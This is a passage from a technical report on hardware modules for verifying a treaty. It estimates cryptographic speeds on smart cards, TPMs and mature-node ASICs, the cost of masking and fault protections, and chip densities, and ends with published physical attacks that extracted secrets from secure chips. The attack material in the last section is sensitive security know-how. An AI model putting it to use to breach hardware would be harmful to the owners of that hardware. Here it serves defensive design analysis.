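That takes 13 milliseconds at 50 MHz and 33 milliseconds at 20 MHz. Measured times for recent cards and TPMs are 25 to 36 milliseconds, so a slow clock and a modest multiplier can explain most of the delay. At 150 MHz, the speed of Microchip's security block, the same number of clock cycles would take 4.3 milliseconds, and Microchip reports 2.9 milliseconds.

The clock is slow because the chip has very little power. A contactless card takes its energy from the reader's radio field and may have only about ten milliwatts to work with. The power that a digital circuit uses for switching is approximately

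*P = C × V² × f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance being switched, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency. Doubling the clock doubles the power, as does running twice as many circuits at once. A treaty module would sit beside accelerators that each draw hundreds of watts, so it could easily use a few watts itself. That is a few hundred times what a contactless card gets, and designers could spend it on a faster clock, more circuits or both, without changing the node.

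Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *SvTPM*, showed that TPM functions run much faster on a powerful processor. They compared a physical TPM from Nationz with two software TPMs on an Intel server processor. One software TPM was unprotected, and the other, SvTPM, ran inside SGX, an Intel processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The physical TPM took an average of 5.17 seconds to create an RSA key, compared with 42 milliseconds for the unprotected software TPM and 47 milliseconds for SvTPM.

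RSA key creation makes the gap look unusually large. The chip has to find two prime numbers of about 1,024 bits each, and only about one odd number in 355 of that size is prime, so it must generate and test hundreds of candidates. The time this takes varies greatly with luck. Signing is a more useful comparison, because a module would create its main key only once. SvTPM signed about 13 times as fast as the physical chip. It was slightly slower at AES, so the hardware TPM's slow clock cannot have mattered much for AES.

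### The bus

A TPM exchanges data with its computer over a bus, a shared set of wires that carries one bit or a few bits at a time. Infineon sells nearly the same TPM for two kinds of bus. The SLB 9672 uses SPI, which ran at 43 MHz in wolfSSL's test, and the SLB 9673 uses the older I²C, which ran at 400 kHz. BSI (2026) covered both chips in a single certificate, which suggests that they are very similar.

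With the slow bus, signing took twice as long and hashing took 13 times as long. This is consistent with the bus causing the slowdown, because hashing sends much more data over the bus than a signature request does.

Bus speed only partly explains how slowly these chips hash. I²C needs nine clock ticks to carry a byte, so at 400 kHz it can carry about 44 kilobytes a second, but the SLB 9673 hashed only 6.6 kilobytes a second. SPI at 43 MHz can carry more than five megabytes a second, but the SLB 9672 hashed only 85 kilobytes a second. Its predecessor, the SLB 9670, hashed 137 kilobytes a second at the same bus speed. On SPI, therefore, the limit is in the chip or in how the chip and the computer take turns.

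Microchip's security block hashes more than a thousand times as fast as the SLB 9672, although its clock is only three to seven times as fast as a typical card's. Most of that advantage must come from a wider hashing circuit and from memory on the same chip, which gives data a short path to the circuit. A module that hashes traffic would need both, and would have to receive the data through a proper network connection. Encryption speed also depends on the mode, so designers should check the figure for the exact mode they need. Microchip gives 1,070 megabits a second for plain AES-128 but only 140 for AES-GCM, which also detects changes to the data.

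### Command handling and protective checks

Each request also requires some fixed work. The chip has to check that the command is well formed and that the user is allowed to give it, then find the key and load it into the right circuit. On the P71D321, loading an AES key takes 3.5 milliseconds, while encrypting 256 bytes with it takes 2.0 milliseconds. Storing results permanently is slow too. The same card takes 0.17 milliseconds to copy 256 bytes within its working memory and 5.9 milliseconds within its permanent memory.

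Card designers have long known about these overheads. Markantonakis, in *Is the Performance of Smart Card Crytographic Functions the Real Bottleneck?*, an early study written at Visa, argued that other factors besides cryptography added substantially to the delay in a card transaction. Svenda and colleagues complain that some manufacturers quote the raw speed of the encryption circuit and ignore the time needed to load keys and move data.

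Software written for the card's general-purpose processor is slower still. When Masaryk University ran AES as a Java program on the P71D321, one 16-byte block took 173 milliseconds, about 1,400 times as long per byte as on the card's AES circuit. The five basic jobs of a verification module should therefore run on dedicated circuits wherever they handle a lot of data.

Secure chips also do extra work to protect against attacks. The P71D321 takes 147 milliseconds to make an RSA signature by the direct method, or 55 by a shortcut that works with the key's two prime factors separately. If an attacker disturbs one half of the shortcut calculation, the faulty signature can reveal the key, so a well-designed chip checks the signature before releasing it. On the P71D321, the checking operation takes only 4.3 milliseconds.

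Other protections slow chips down more. Infineon's Integrity Guard design has two processor cores that check each other's work and keep data encrypted while they process it, which uses silicon and power that could have made the chip faster. Chips also add random values to their calculations and try to make every signature take the same time, since researchers have extracted keys from certified TPMs by timing their signatures. A treaty module would face stronger attackers than a bank card, so it would need at least as much of this protection.

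### One signature request, from command to reply

Suppose a computer has a sensor log and wants the SLB 9672 to sign it with a P-256 key that needs no password.

1. The computer hashes the log itself, because sending a long log to the TPM at 85 kilobytes a second would take far longer. It now has 32 bytes to sign.
2. It builds a command of 73 bytes. The first ten give the type of message, its length and the code for "sign". The rest identify the key, carry the authorisation and the 32-byte hash, and specify the signature scheme.
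3. It asks the TPM whether it is ready, waits for a yes, and sends the command in small bursts. After the last one it tells the TPM to start.
4. The TPM checks the command and the authorisation and finds the private key *d*.
5. It generates a secret random number *k*. At the chip's measured rate of 22 kilobytes of random data a second, this takes about 1.4 milliseconds.
6. It multiplies a fixed point *G* on the elliptic curve by *k*, which is the slow part. The horizontal coordinate of the result becomes *r*, the first half of the signature. With *h* for the hash and *n* for a fixed large number, the second half is *s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n*.
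7. The computer keeps asking whether the answer is ready. When it is, the computer reads a reply of 91 bytes, of which 64 are the signature.

The whole exchange takes 36 milliseconds on average. The command and reply total 164 bytes, which take about 0.03 milliseconds to transfer at 43 MHz, plus some time for status checks. The SLB 9672 completes an RSA public-key operation, which needs very little arithmetic, in 9 milliseconds, so command handling and transfer probably take no more than about 9 of the 36 milliseconds. That would leave 27 or more for handling the key, generating the random number and doing the elliptic-curve arithmetic.

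The same 164 bytes need 3.7 milliseconds to cross the SLB 9673's slow bus, but the measured time rises by 36 milliseconds. Most of the extra delay presumably comes from pauses between bursts and from status checks, which also cross the bus.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can solve the equation in step 6 for *d* and sign anything from then on. The chip therefore cannot simply use the fastest multiplication method. Faster methods often skip work when a bit of *k* is zero, and an attacker could learn something about *k* from the time saved.

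The first step matters most for a treaty module, because whoever computes the hash can lie about the data. In this example the computer did the hashing, and in a treaty that computer would belong to the host state. A module meant to attest to traffic therefore has to do the hashing itself, and cards and TPMs are slow at that.

### Post-quantum cards and TPMs

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Infineon expects such a machine by about 2035 or earlier (*Security in the era of quantum computing*, 2026), when a treaty could still be in force. The main replacements are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key.

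The best-known early measurement on a card chip comes from the 2018 paper *Implementing RLWE-based Schemes Using an RSA Co-Processor*. Albrecht and colleagues ran a variant of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, on an Infineon SLE 78. Generating a key took 79.6 milliseconds. Encapsulation, in which one side creates a secret and locks it with the other's public key, took 102.4 milliseconds, and unlocking the secret took 132.7 milliseconds.

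The chip had no circuit for multiplying polynomials, Kyber's main operation. It had one for multiplying the huge integers used in RSA, so Albrecht and colleagues packed each polynomial into an integer. For example, to multiply 3*x* + 2 by 4*x* + 5, put *x* = 100 and calculate 302 × 405 = 122,310. The digit pairs 12, 23 and 10 are the coefficients of the answer, 12*x*² + 23*x* + 10. They also replaced Kyber's hash functions with ones the chip could run quickly, so the result was not compatible with the later standard. Still, the experiment showed that a chip designed years before the standard could run this kind of cryptography in about a tenth of a second.

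Infineon now supplies its SLC27 card chip with a Common Criteria-certified software library for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Electronics Media's *Infineon’s PQC-certified contactless and dual-interface security controller*. The chip belongs to the 28 nm TEGRION family, so it is evidence for a node just below the mature range.

TPMs are slightly behind. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM* describes one of the first TPMs to run both algorithms in hardware, which was then in public pre-production, but gives no timings. Quantum Computing Report lists an 80 MHz processor for it. SEALSQ's *QVault TPM* lists samples as planned for November 2026 and FIPS certification as still under way. Infineon intends to put both algorithms into its next TPM, according to AAP's *Infineon advances Physical AI security against quantum-era threats with certified TPM solution*.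 Infineon's current TPM already protects firmware updates against quantum attacks.

The size of the new signatures may matter as much as the arithmetic. If data crossed the bus at the speeds in wolfSSL's hashing tests, sending a 3,309-byte ML-DSA-65 signature would take about 38 milliseconds from an SLB 9672 and about half a second from an SLB 9673. The SLB 9672 now takes about 38 milliseconds to make an entire P-256 signature. Standard ML-DSA also takes the whole message as input, so a long log would have to cross the bus too, but the QVault supports a version that accepts a hash instead.

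Infineon rates SLH-DSA, a post-quantum signature scheme built only from hash functions, as unsuitable for secure elements. Even its faster versions need about 100,000 hash calculations per signature. At the speed Masaryk University measured on the P71D321, roughly 1.7 milliseconds per block of input, one signature would take almost three minutes. Infineon recommends two related schemes, XMSS and LMS, for checking signatures, which takes far fewer hashes. A module could use them for secure boot, where it only needs to check the signature on its firmware.

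### A floor for the node

The makers of these chips had little reason to make them faster. A contactless payment may take up to 300 milliseconds, so cutting a signature from 33 milliseconds to 3 would save at most a tenth of the allowed time. The circuits needed for this would add to the cost of every card, and the card might not have enough power to run them. A TPM checks a laptop's start-up and unlocks its disk, and few owners would pay more to save a fraction of a second there.

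The measurements are therefore lower bounds. At 40 nm, a certified, mass-produced chip can make at least 30 P-256 signatures a second and encrypt at least 1 megabit a second, on a card's power supply and with a card's protections switched on. At 90 nm, the figures are at least 17 signatures and 0.2 megabits a second. The TPMs and Microchip's security block add little to this evidence because their process nodes are unconfirmed.

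The speeds measured on smart cards and TPMs are a lower bound on what a 40 nm chip could do. That bound is already high enough for holding keys, signing reports and attesting firmware, since a module that signed one report a second would use about 3% of the P71D321's capacity. It is too low to be useful for hashing or encrypting a live data stream, and the measurements cannot show how much faster a 40 nm chip could be.

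## How fast cryptographic circuits can run at 130 to 40 nm

Engineers have built a 65 nm SHA-256 circuit that hashes 5.4 gigabits a second and occupies less than 0.04 mm². That is more than 20,000 times the speed of NXP's 40 nm card chip on short inputs, even though the card chip uses a denser process. Circuits designed for speed are therefore better evidence than card chips of how fast cryptography can run on a given node.

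### The throughput formula

Most cryptographic circuits take in a fixed-size block of data and repeat a simple step, called a round, until they have finished the block. Three numbers determine their speed:

*throughput = bits per block × clock frequency ÷ cycles per block*

*Computer and Network Security* (2020) applies this formula to an AES design for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A clock of 1,102.5 MHz and ten cycles per 128-bit block give 14.1 Gbit/s. The clock speed is an estimate from design software and is higher than FPGAs usually reach, so the example illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence of real throughput.

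A more cautious assumption for mature nodes is 200 MHz. If a circuit completes one round per clock cycle, the formula gives these speeds:

| Function | Bits per block | Cycles per block | Throughput at 200 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 128 | 10 | 2.56 Gbit/s |
| SHA-256 | 512 | 64 | 1.6 Gbit/s |
| SHA3-256 | 1,088 | 24 | 9.1 Gbit/s |

SHA-3 is the newer US hash standard, based on the Keccak algorithm that NIST chose in a public competition. It processes about twice as much data per block as SHA-256 in fewer than half as many cycles, so it is more than five times as fast at the same clock speed.

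The process node affects only the clock frequency. In each cycle, signals pass through a chain of logic gates and must settle before the next cycle begins, which gives them 5 nanoseconds at 200 MHz. Smaller transistors switch faster, so the same chain settles sooner and allows a faster clock. The designer chooses the number of cycles per block, and can fit two rounds into one slow cycle or spread one round over two fast ones.

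### Speeds measured on fabricated chips

The best evidence at 130 nm comes from *ASIC Implementations of Five SHA-3 Finalists*, for which Guo, Srivastav and colleagues built a chip containing SHA-256 and the five finalists in NIST's SHA-3 competition. SHA-256 ran at 200 MHz and took 68 cycles per block, four more than in the worked example, for a throughput of 1.51 Gbit/s. Keccak ran at 250 MHz and reached 10.7 Gbit/s. Guo and colleagues relaxed their clock targets to limit the area of the six circuits, so circuits at 130 nm could probably run somewhat faster.

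*Lessons Learned from Designing a 65 nm ASIC*, by Gürkaynak, Gaj and colleagues, describes a 65 nm chip with two independent designs for each of the same six functions. The faster SHA-256 circuit reached 5.41 Gbit/s and the faster Keccak circuit 32.3 Gbit/s, measured on a single chip at room temperature. In simulations with a low supply voltage at 125 °C, they reached 4.2 and 22.0 Gbit/s. A module in a sealed enclosure beside hot accelerators should be designed for the lower figures.

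There is less data for 90 nm. An early version of BLAKE, another finalist, reached 7.3 Gbit/s at that node. The later version needs 14 rounds instead of 10, which would reduce the throughput to about 5.2 Gbit/s. That estimate falls between the 2.1 Gbit/s that Guo and colleagues measured for the later version at 130 nm and the 7.2 Gbit/s that Gürkaynak and colleagues measured at 65 nm.

The fastest AES chip was designed at Intel on a 45 nm process. *53 Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator for content-protection* (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2011) reports measured speeds of 53 Gbit/s with 128-bit keys, 44 with 192-bit keys and 38 with 256-bit keys. AES needs 10, 12 and 14 rounds for those key sizes. The circuit contains two rounds, so it would take five, six or seven cycles per block, which implies a clock of about 2.07 GHz at all three speeds.

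Few states could copy that clock speed. Intel made the circuit on a process for high-performance processors, whereas secure chips usually use slower processes that leak less current. One 40 nm research chip, made on a low-power TSMC process, ran at 72 MHz. Its AES circuit needed 11 cycles per block, which works out at 0.84 Gbit/s. Its designers prioritized low energy use over speed, so 40 nm probably allows several times that clock speed. Even so, 2 GHz would be a poor basis for planning.

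*Low Latency 256-bit F_p ECDSA Signature Generation Crypto Processor* (Sugiyama, Awano and Ikeda, 2018) describes a 65 nm circuit that generates a signature in 31.3 microseconds at 238 MHz. That is about 32,000 signatures a second, compared with 30 for NXP's 40 nm card. Each signature takes about 7,450 cycles, compared with the earlier estimate of 650,000 for a chip with a small 32-bit multiplier. A signature requires about 5,000 large multiplications, so the circuit must finish one every cycle or two. It therefore probably has a multiplier that handles most or all of a 256-bit number at once.

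Choosing a different elliptic curve can also make signing faster. *Fourℚ on ASIC* describes a 65 nm chip for Fourℚ, a curve designed for fast arithmetic. The chip completes the main step of a signature in 10.1 microseconds, 3.66 times as fast as the P-256 circuit it was compared with. Both signature chips use a low-power 65 nm process that places transistors on a thin insulating layer, so an ordinary 65 nm process might give different results.

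The table gives area in gate equivalents, the usual unit for comparing circuits across nodes. One gate equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic gates.

| Node | Circuit | Clock | Speed | Gates | Power at that speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | SHA-256 | 200 MHz | 1.51 Gbit/s | 21,700 | About 21 mW | Guo and colleagues |
| 130 nm | Keccak | 250 MHz | 10.7 Gbit/s | 42,500 | About 96 mW | Guo and colleagues |
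| 65 nm | SHA-256 | 687 MHz | 5.41 Gbit/s | 25,100 | About 22 mW | Gürkaynak and colleagues |
| 65 nm | Keccak | 712 MHz | 32.3 Gbit/s | 46,300 | About 166 mW | Gürkaynak and colleagues |
| 65 nm | ECDSA signing, 256-bit | 238 MHz | 32,000 signatures/s | Unconfirmed | About 105 mW | Sugiyama and colleagues |
| 65 nm | Fourℚ multiplication | Unconfirmed | 99,000 operations/s | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | *Fourℚ on ASIC* |
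| 45 nm | AES-128 | About 2,070 MHz | 53 Gbit/s | Unconfirmed (0.052 mm²) | 125 mW | Mathew and colleagues |

Only the AES power figure is a direct measurement at full speed. Guo and colleagues measured power at 50 MHz, and Gürkaynak and colleagues measured it at 2.488 Gbit/s. The table gives their results scaled up in proportion to speed. The signing figure is the energy per signature divided by the time per signature, which assumes both were measured at the same voltage.

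SHA-256 ran 3.6 times as fast at 65 nm as at 130 nm, and Keccak ran 3.0 times as fast. Some of that gain may be due to differences in design teams and test conditions, so a factor of about three seems a fair estimate of the speedup from the process. A module that can use a few watts has enough power for any of these circuits.

The Intel circuit also suggests that power does not limit encryption speed on cards. When Mathew and colleagues lowered its supply from 1.1 to 0.32 volts, it still encrypted 800 megabits a second using only 0.4 milliwatts. A contactless card has about ten milliwatts available, yet NXP's 40 nm card encrypts only 1.05 megabits a second. The comparison leaves out the card's processor, memory and protections, but the AES circuit alone could clearly be much faster within the same power budget.

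### How far to trust simulations

Many published speeds are estimates for designs that nobody has manufactured. In the first step, called synthesis, design software uses the manufacturer's library of standard gates to turn a description of the circuit into a list of gates and estimate how fast they will switch. This estimate is rough because the lengths of the wires between the gates aren't known yet. The second step, layout, places the gates and routes the wires, which makes the estimate much more accurate.

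Gürkaynak and colleagues recorded their results after each step and found that synthesis estimates could be off by more than 50%. The discrepancy was largest for Keccak, with one version growing by 50% between synthesis and the final chip and the other by 85%. Even results from the same stage can differ for reasons unrelated to the node. In the worst-case layout simulations, one SHA-256 circuit reached 2.3 Gbit/s and the other 4.2 Gbit/s, although they were almost the same size and went through the same tools. A 30% difference between two papers may therefore not come from a difference in process node.

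### Pipelines, streams and trees

A circuit with one copy of the AES round sends each block through it ten times. A pipelined circuit has ten copies in a row, each working on a different block. It finishes a block every cycle, so at 200 MHz it encrypts 25.6 Gbit/s, compared with 2.56 Gbit/s for the single-copy circuit.

Pipelining works only if the circuit can start a block before finishing the previous one. Counter mode allows this because no block depends on another block's result. Each block still passes through every stage, but in a 14-stage pipeline at 200 MHz that takes only 70 nanoseconds.

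The second half of AES-GCM, which detects changes to the data, is harder to speed up. It keeps a running value *Y* and updates it with each encrypted block *C* by the rule *Y ← (Y ⊕ C)·H*, where *H* is a constant derived from the key. Each update needs the previous result. But the rule is simple algebra, so four updates can be written as one:

*Y₄ = (Y₀ ⊕ C₁)·H⁴ ⊕ C₂·H³ ⊕ C₃·H² ⊕ C₄·H*

Four multipliers can calculate these terms at the same time. Satoh's *High-speed Parallelized Hardware Implementation of GCM* proposed such a parallel multiplier with a 14-stage AES pipeline. The four-way version was meant to exceed 100 Gbit/s at 130 nm.

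Simpler designs are fast even at old nodes. *High-speed hardware architectures for authenticated encryption mode GCM* compares several circuits using a 130 nm gate library. One that processes a block every cycle reaches 42.7 Gbit/s with 297,000 gates, and the smallest reaches 6.4 Gbit/s with 73,000. The large circuit needs about 7,000 gates per Gbit/s and the small one about 11,000, so the full pipeline is the better choice for a designer who needs high speed. *A High Speed Architecture for Galois/Counter Mode of Operation (GCM)* (Yang, Mishra and Karri, 2005) reports 34 Gbit/s from a pipelined design at 180 nm, an older node than any considered here.

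Another approach is to run many ordinary AES circuits side by side. Rambus' commercial design, *AES-IP-61 / EIP-61 High speed low latency AES-GCM pipeline, 100Gbps*, has 28 of them and is rated at 134 Gbit/s with a 525 MHz clock. That rate is consistent with each circuit taking 14 cycles per block, the number of rounds for a 256-bit key. Rambus rates the circuit that detects changes to the data at 119 Gbit/s. Every block must also pass through this circuit, so the lower figure is the safer estimate for the whole design.

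| Node | Circuit | Speed | Gates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | AES-GCM, pipelined | 34 Gbit/s | Unconfirmed | Yang and colleagues |
| 130 nm | AES-GCM, one block per cycle | 42.7 Gbit/s | 297,000 | *High-speed hardware architectures* |
| 130 nm | AES-GCM, smallest version | 6.4 Gbit/s | 73,000 | *High-speed hardware architectures* |
| 130 nm | AES-GCM, four-way | Over 100 Gbit/s | Unconfirmed | Satoh |
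| Unconfirmed | AES-GCM, 28 AES circuits | 119–134 Gbit/s | 890,000 | Rambus |

The four designs with a known node are simulations, and the last row gives the vendor's own figures. Judging by the gap Gürkaynak and colleagues found between simulation and silicon, the simulated speeds could fall by a third or more in a real chip. A single 130 nm chip could still encrypt tens of gigabits a second.

Hashing is different. SHA-256 mixes each block into the result of the one before:

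*Sᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ)*

The function *f* is deliberately complicated, so it has no algebraic shortcut like the one for GCM. A second SHA-256 circuit cannot speed up the same stream, and most of a pipeline would sit idle. A single stream is therefore limited to about 1.5 Gbit/s at 130 nm and 5.4 Gbit/s at 65 nm, unless a designer finds a faster way to compute each round.

To go faster, a module has to divide the data. If the traffic consists of many connections, the module can hash each one separately. It needs about 100 bytes of memory per connection to hold the intermediate result and any incomplete block, so 1,000 connections need about 100 KB.

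The alternative is a hash tree. The module cuts the data into pieces, hashes them in parallel, and then repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until one is left. With 4,096-byte pieces, SHA-256 needs 65 blocks per piece, including one for padding, and the tree adds about two more, for a total of about 67 blocks instead of 64, or 5% extra work. A tree also suits the random challenges that Cankaya and colleagues propose, because the host state can prove that one piece belongs to the tree without producing the rest. For a tree of a million pieces, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

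Both sides have to agree on the piece size and the shape of the tree beforehand, or the inspectors will compute a different hash from the same data.

### Dedicated circuits matter more than the node

A simulation at 22 nm, outside the mature range, shows how much a designer can gain without changing the node. In *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA*, Tomasi, Schöffel and colleagues (2026) ran Mirath, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, on a small processor at 500 MHz. One signature took 28.9 seconds and needed 377 KB of working memory.

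They first rewrote the software to recalculate values instead of storing them. This reduced the memory to 35 KB but raised the time to 108 seconds, nearly all of it spent on AES. Adding one AES circuit, which accounted for less than 5% of the final area, cut the time to 0.43 seconds. With five dedicated circuits, it fell to 2.99 milliseconds, about 9,700 times faster than the original software. Moving from 130 to 65 nm gives a factor of about three.

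A treaty is unlikely to use Mirath, since NIST did not advance it to the next round of its selection process, but the comparison with SLH-DSA is more relevant. Tomasi and colleagues report that their circuit signs 17.8 times as fast as an SLH-DSA circuit at the same node, which implies that SLH-DSA takes about 53 milliseconds. The earlier estimate for NXP's 40 nm card was almost three minutes. A state that distrusts newer mathematics might prefer SLH-DSA because it relies only on hash functions. A module with dedicated hash circuits could probably use it even at 65 or 130 nm, although each signature would take longer.

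Chips made at 40 nm can run the main post-quantum signature scheme. The same 72 MHz research chip took about 514,000 cycles, or 7 milliseconds, to sign with Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA. It needed 106,000 gates and 40 KB of memory.

Checking signatures can also be fast, which matters if a module receives signed messages from many others. *Low-Latency ECDSA Signature Verification* (Knezevic, Nikov and Rombouts, 2014) describes a circuit for cars that checks 27,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second. The circuit is large, at about a million gates, and its process node is unconfirmed.

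### The cost of masking and fault checks

Nearly all the speeds above come from unprotected circuits. A chip's power use depends on the data it processes, so an attacker who records that power use over many encryptions can work out the key. Masking prevents this by splitting each secret bit *x* into two random shares, *x₀* and *x₁*, with *x = x₀ ⊕ x₁*. Neither share alone reveals anything about *x*.

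The cost depends on the operation. To combine two masked bits by exclusive-or, the circuit handles the shares separately, which doubles the work. An AND operation has to combine every share of one bit with every share of the other:

*xy = x₀y₀ ⊕ x₀y₁ ⊕ x₁y₀ ⊕ x₁y₁*

Masking an AND gate with two shares takes four AND gates, some exclusive-ors, and a fresh random bit to keep the intermediate results from revealing anything. An exclusive-or gate needs only two gates. A typical cipher contains both operations, so masking it with two shares should take two to four times as many gates, plus extra registers. Three shares resist stronger attacks but need nine AND gates for each original one.

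Supplying the random bits for masking can be as much of a burden as the gates. One AES round, including its share of the key preparation, uses 20 copies of a lookup function that takes about 32 AND gates in a compact design. At one random bit per AND gate, a masked version could need 640 random bits per round, or 128 Gbit/s at 200 million rounds a second. Designers reduce the number by carefully reusing random bits, but the module would still need a fast generator of its own. The generator in Infineon's SLB 9672 TPM produces 22 kilobytes a second, or about 0.0002 Gbit/s.

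Masking also adds registers inside each round, which hold signals back until all the shares are ready. A round can then take several cycles instead of one, which slows a circuit with a single copy of the round by the same factor. A pipelined circuit gains extra stages but still finishes one block per cycle.

Researchers have tried many of these protections on silicon at mature nodes. *ISO/IEC 18033-3 Standard Cryptographic LSI* (AIST, 2009) describes a Japanese test chip with 14 AES circuits, made at both 130 nm and 90 nm for researchers to attack. Some of the circuits use masking, and one uses WDDL, which pairs each gate with another that gives the opposite output, so that total power stays nearly constant. WDDL needs at least twice as many gates, and it can run at only about half the speed because the circuit has to reset every gate before each calculation.

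The AIST chip had to comply with export controls, so its designers fixed 72 of the 128 key bits. Treaty partners who exchanged modules with full-strength encryption might need an exemption from similar rules.

Fault injection needs a separate defence. The simplest is to do each calculation twice and release the result only if both answers agree. This doubles the area if the circuit is duplicated, or halves the speed if one circuit does both calculations. An attacker who disturbs both calculations in the same way can still get a wrong answer through, so designers may run the second copy a few cycles later. If masking triples a circuit's area and duplication then doubles it, the protected version is six times as large as the original. This is a planning estimate, and clever designs can be smaller.

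Protections for signing add less overhead than those for encryption. One common method adds a random multiple of a fixed number to the secret *k*, which changes the sequence of steps but not the result. If this lengthens *k* from 256 to 320 bits, signing takes 25% longer. Sugiyama and colleagues' circuit would still produce about 3,000 signatures a second even if it ran ten times slower.

A circuit that hashes a data centre's traffic does not need masking, because it uses no key and the host state, the only party close enough to measure its power consumption, already has the data.

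Fault checks are still useful there because a well-timed fault might make the circuit skip a block, and the host state could then send data that no hash covers. Using two copies of the circuit and comparing their results makes this harder. A random error would only hurt the host state, since the hash would not match its own records. Any hash calculation that involves a secret, such as part of a post-quantum signature, still needs masking.

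### Gates and memory per square millimetre

The two hash chips also show how much logic fits on a mature chip. The basic gate takes up 5.76 µm² in the 130 nm library that Guo and colleagues used and 1.44 µm² in the 65 nm library that Gürkaynak and colleagues used. The ratio is exactly four, as expected if both dimensions halve. The table scales the 65 nm figure to estimate the gate's area at 90 and 40 nm.

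Gates never fill the whole area, because wires and power lines need room. Guo and colleagues filled 73% of theirs, and the table assumes the same figure throughout. A typical cell of static memory, the fast working memory made from ordinary transistors, takes up about 2.4, 1.0, 0.5 or 0.25 µm² per bit at the four nodes, respectively. The memory column doubles these sizes to allow for the circuits that read and write the cells.

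| Node | Area of one gate | Usable gates per mm² | Working memory per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 5.76 µm² | 127,000 | About 25 KB |
| 90 nm | 2.8 µm² (scaled) | 260,000 | About 60 KB |
| 65 nm | 1.44 µm² | 510,000 | About 120 KB |
| 40 nm | 0.55 µm² (scaled) | 1,300,000 | About 240 KB |

The 40 nm research chip is a rough check on the last row. At these densities, its cryptographic part should take up about 0.25 mm², and it actually takes up 0.28 mm².

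Density matters more once protections are included. With a sixfold allowance for masking and duplication, the 42.7 Gbit/s AES-GCM circuit would grow from 297,000 gates to about 1.8 million. It would take up 14 mm² at 130 nm, larger than a whole bank card chip but not unusual for a processor, and about 1.3 mm² at 40 nm. The 100 KB of memory needed to track 1,000 hash streams takes up about 4 mm² at 130 nm and less than 0.5 mm² at 40 nm.

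### Getting data into the chip

A fast circuit is useful only if data can reach it fast enough. The 65 nm hash chip's package had only 56 pins, far too few to supply 32 Gbit/s, so Gürkaynak and colleagues put a pseudorandom generator on the chip to produce 64 bits of test data per cycle. Guo and colleagues also ran their hash circuits from a fast internal clock and exchanged external data through a much slower 16-bit interface. Both chips show that the arithmetic can run at these speeds, but neither received data that fast from another device.

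Commercial network chips and FPGAs fill that gap. Their serial links send bits one after another over a pair of wires. Xilinx's 65 nm Virtex-5 FPGAs had links of up to 6.5 Gbit/s each, and links on Altera's 40 nm Stratix IV GT reached 11.3 Gbit/s. Broadcom's Trident, a 40 nm switch chip from about 2010, connected 64 Ethernet ports of 10 Gbit/s each, for a total of 640 Gbit/s in each direction.

A server connection of 100 gigabytes per second carries 800 Gbit/s, slightly more than Trident could handle. A module at 40 nm would need about 80 links of 10 Gbit/s to receive the data, and another 80 if it also had to forward it. Hashing the data would take about 25 Keccak circuits like the 65 nm one, which together have about 1.2 million gates and occupy less than 3 mm² at that node.

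For a module that handles a full-speed connection, the links may therefore be harder to build than the cryptography. The links are precise analogue circuits that engineers have to redesign for each process, so a state that can make digital chips at 40 nm might still lack them.

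## How secure chips and enclosures resist tampering, and how they have been defeated

Small research teams have extracted secrets from several commercial secure chips. Breaking a new design usually takes them weeks or months, but repeating the attack on another chip of that design takes days or even minutes. In some cases they extracted other stored data but not the chip's private signing keys. For a treaty, the private key matters most, since a host state with a copy could sign false reports.

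Engineers classify physical attacks by how far they intrude into the chip. A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package closed, a semi-invasive attack opens the package without touching the circuit, and an invasive attack touches or cuts the wiring. According to Hériveaux's *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory*, invasive attacks can require many months and equipment costing up to millions of dollars, whereas an attacker can find some semi-invasive weaknesses within a week. Hériveaux works at Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes hardware wallets (devices that store cryptocurrency keys).

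### Opening the chip and probing its wires

A chip moves its secrets between memory and processor over an internal bus. An attacker who removes the package and rests fine needles on the bus wires can record everything the wires carry.

The usual defence is a shield in the top layer of metal, a dense maze of wires that covers the circuit. The chip sends signals through the maze and shuts down or erases its keys if the signals fail to arrive, as happens when a needle breaks a wire on its way down to the circuit. Hériveaux found a shield of this kind under the package of Microchip's ATECC508A, a small chip that stores keys for connected devices. A skilled attacker can get past a shield with a focused ion beam, a microscope that can also cut and deposit metal, by rerouting part of the maze so that the signals still arrive.

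Many chips also encrypt their memory, so needles placed on the memory's wires pick up only scrambled data. But an ordinary processor cannot run encrypted instructions, so they have to appear in readable form somewhere on the chip. Tarnovsky (2010), in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, treats finding that place as routine.

Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security company, had just done this to an Infineon SLE 66 CL PE. Infineon used the same design in TPMs and in chips for satellite television equipment and game consoles. Tarnovsky got past the shield and read the stored data, including encryption keys, without setting off the chip's defences. The work took about nine months according to Wilson (2010), *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, or six according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. Tarnovsky said he spent most of that time learning how to do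 it. He used up many chips and needles, and microscope time cost $350 an hour, so even 1,000 hours would have cost only $350,000.

Infineon and the Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, both gave responses that are reasonable for laptops. Infineon told CBS News it had known such an attack was possible and considered the risk manageable, partly because each attack gives access to only one computer. The Trusted Computing Group said it had never claimed that a chip could withstand an attacker with enough time, equipment, know-how and money.

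Infineon's Integrity Guard design makes this kind of attack much harder because it keeps data encrypted inside the processor as well, so needles on the bus would pick up only encrypted data. An attacker would have to probe the processor's internal circuits, which are smaller and harder to interpret.

### Reading the memory

An attacker can also leave the chip switched off, so that none of its sensors work, and examine the memory cells under a microscope. Mask ROM is the easiest to read because its contents are part of the chip's physical pattern. Flash is harder because it stores bits as trapped charge. However, *Compromising devices security via NVM controller vulnerability* (2020), a University of Cambridge talk, lists direct electron-microscope images of flash contents among results from 2016.

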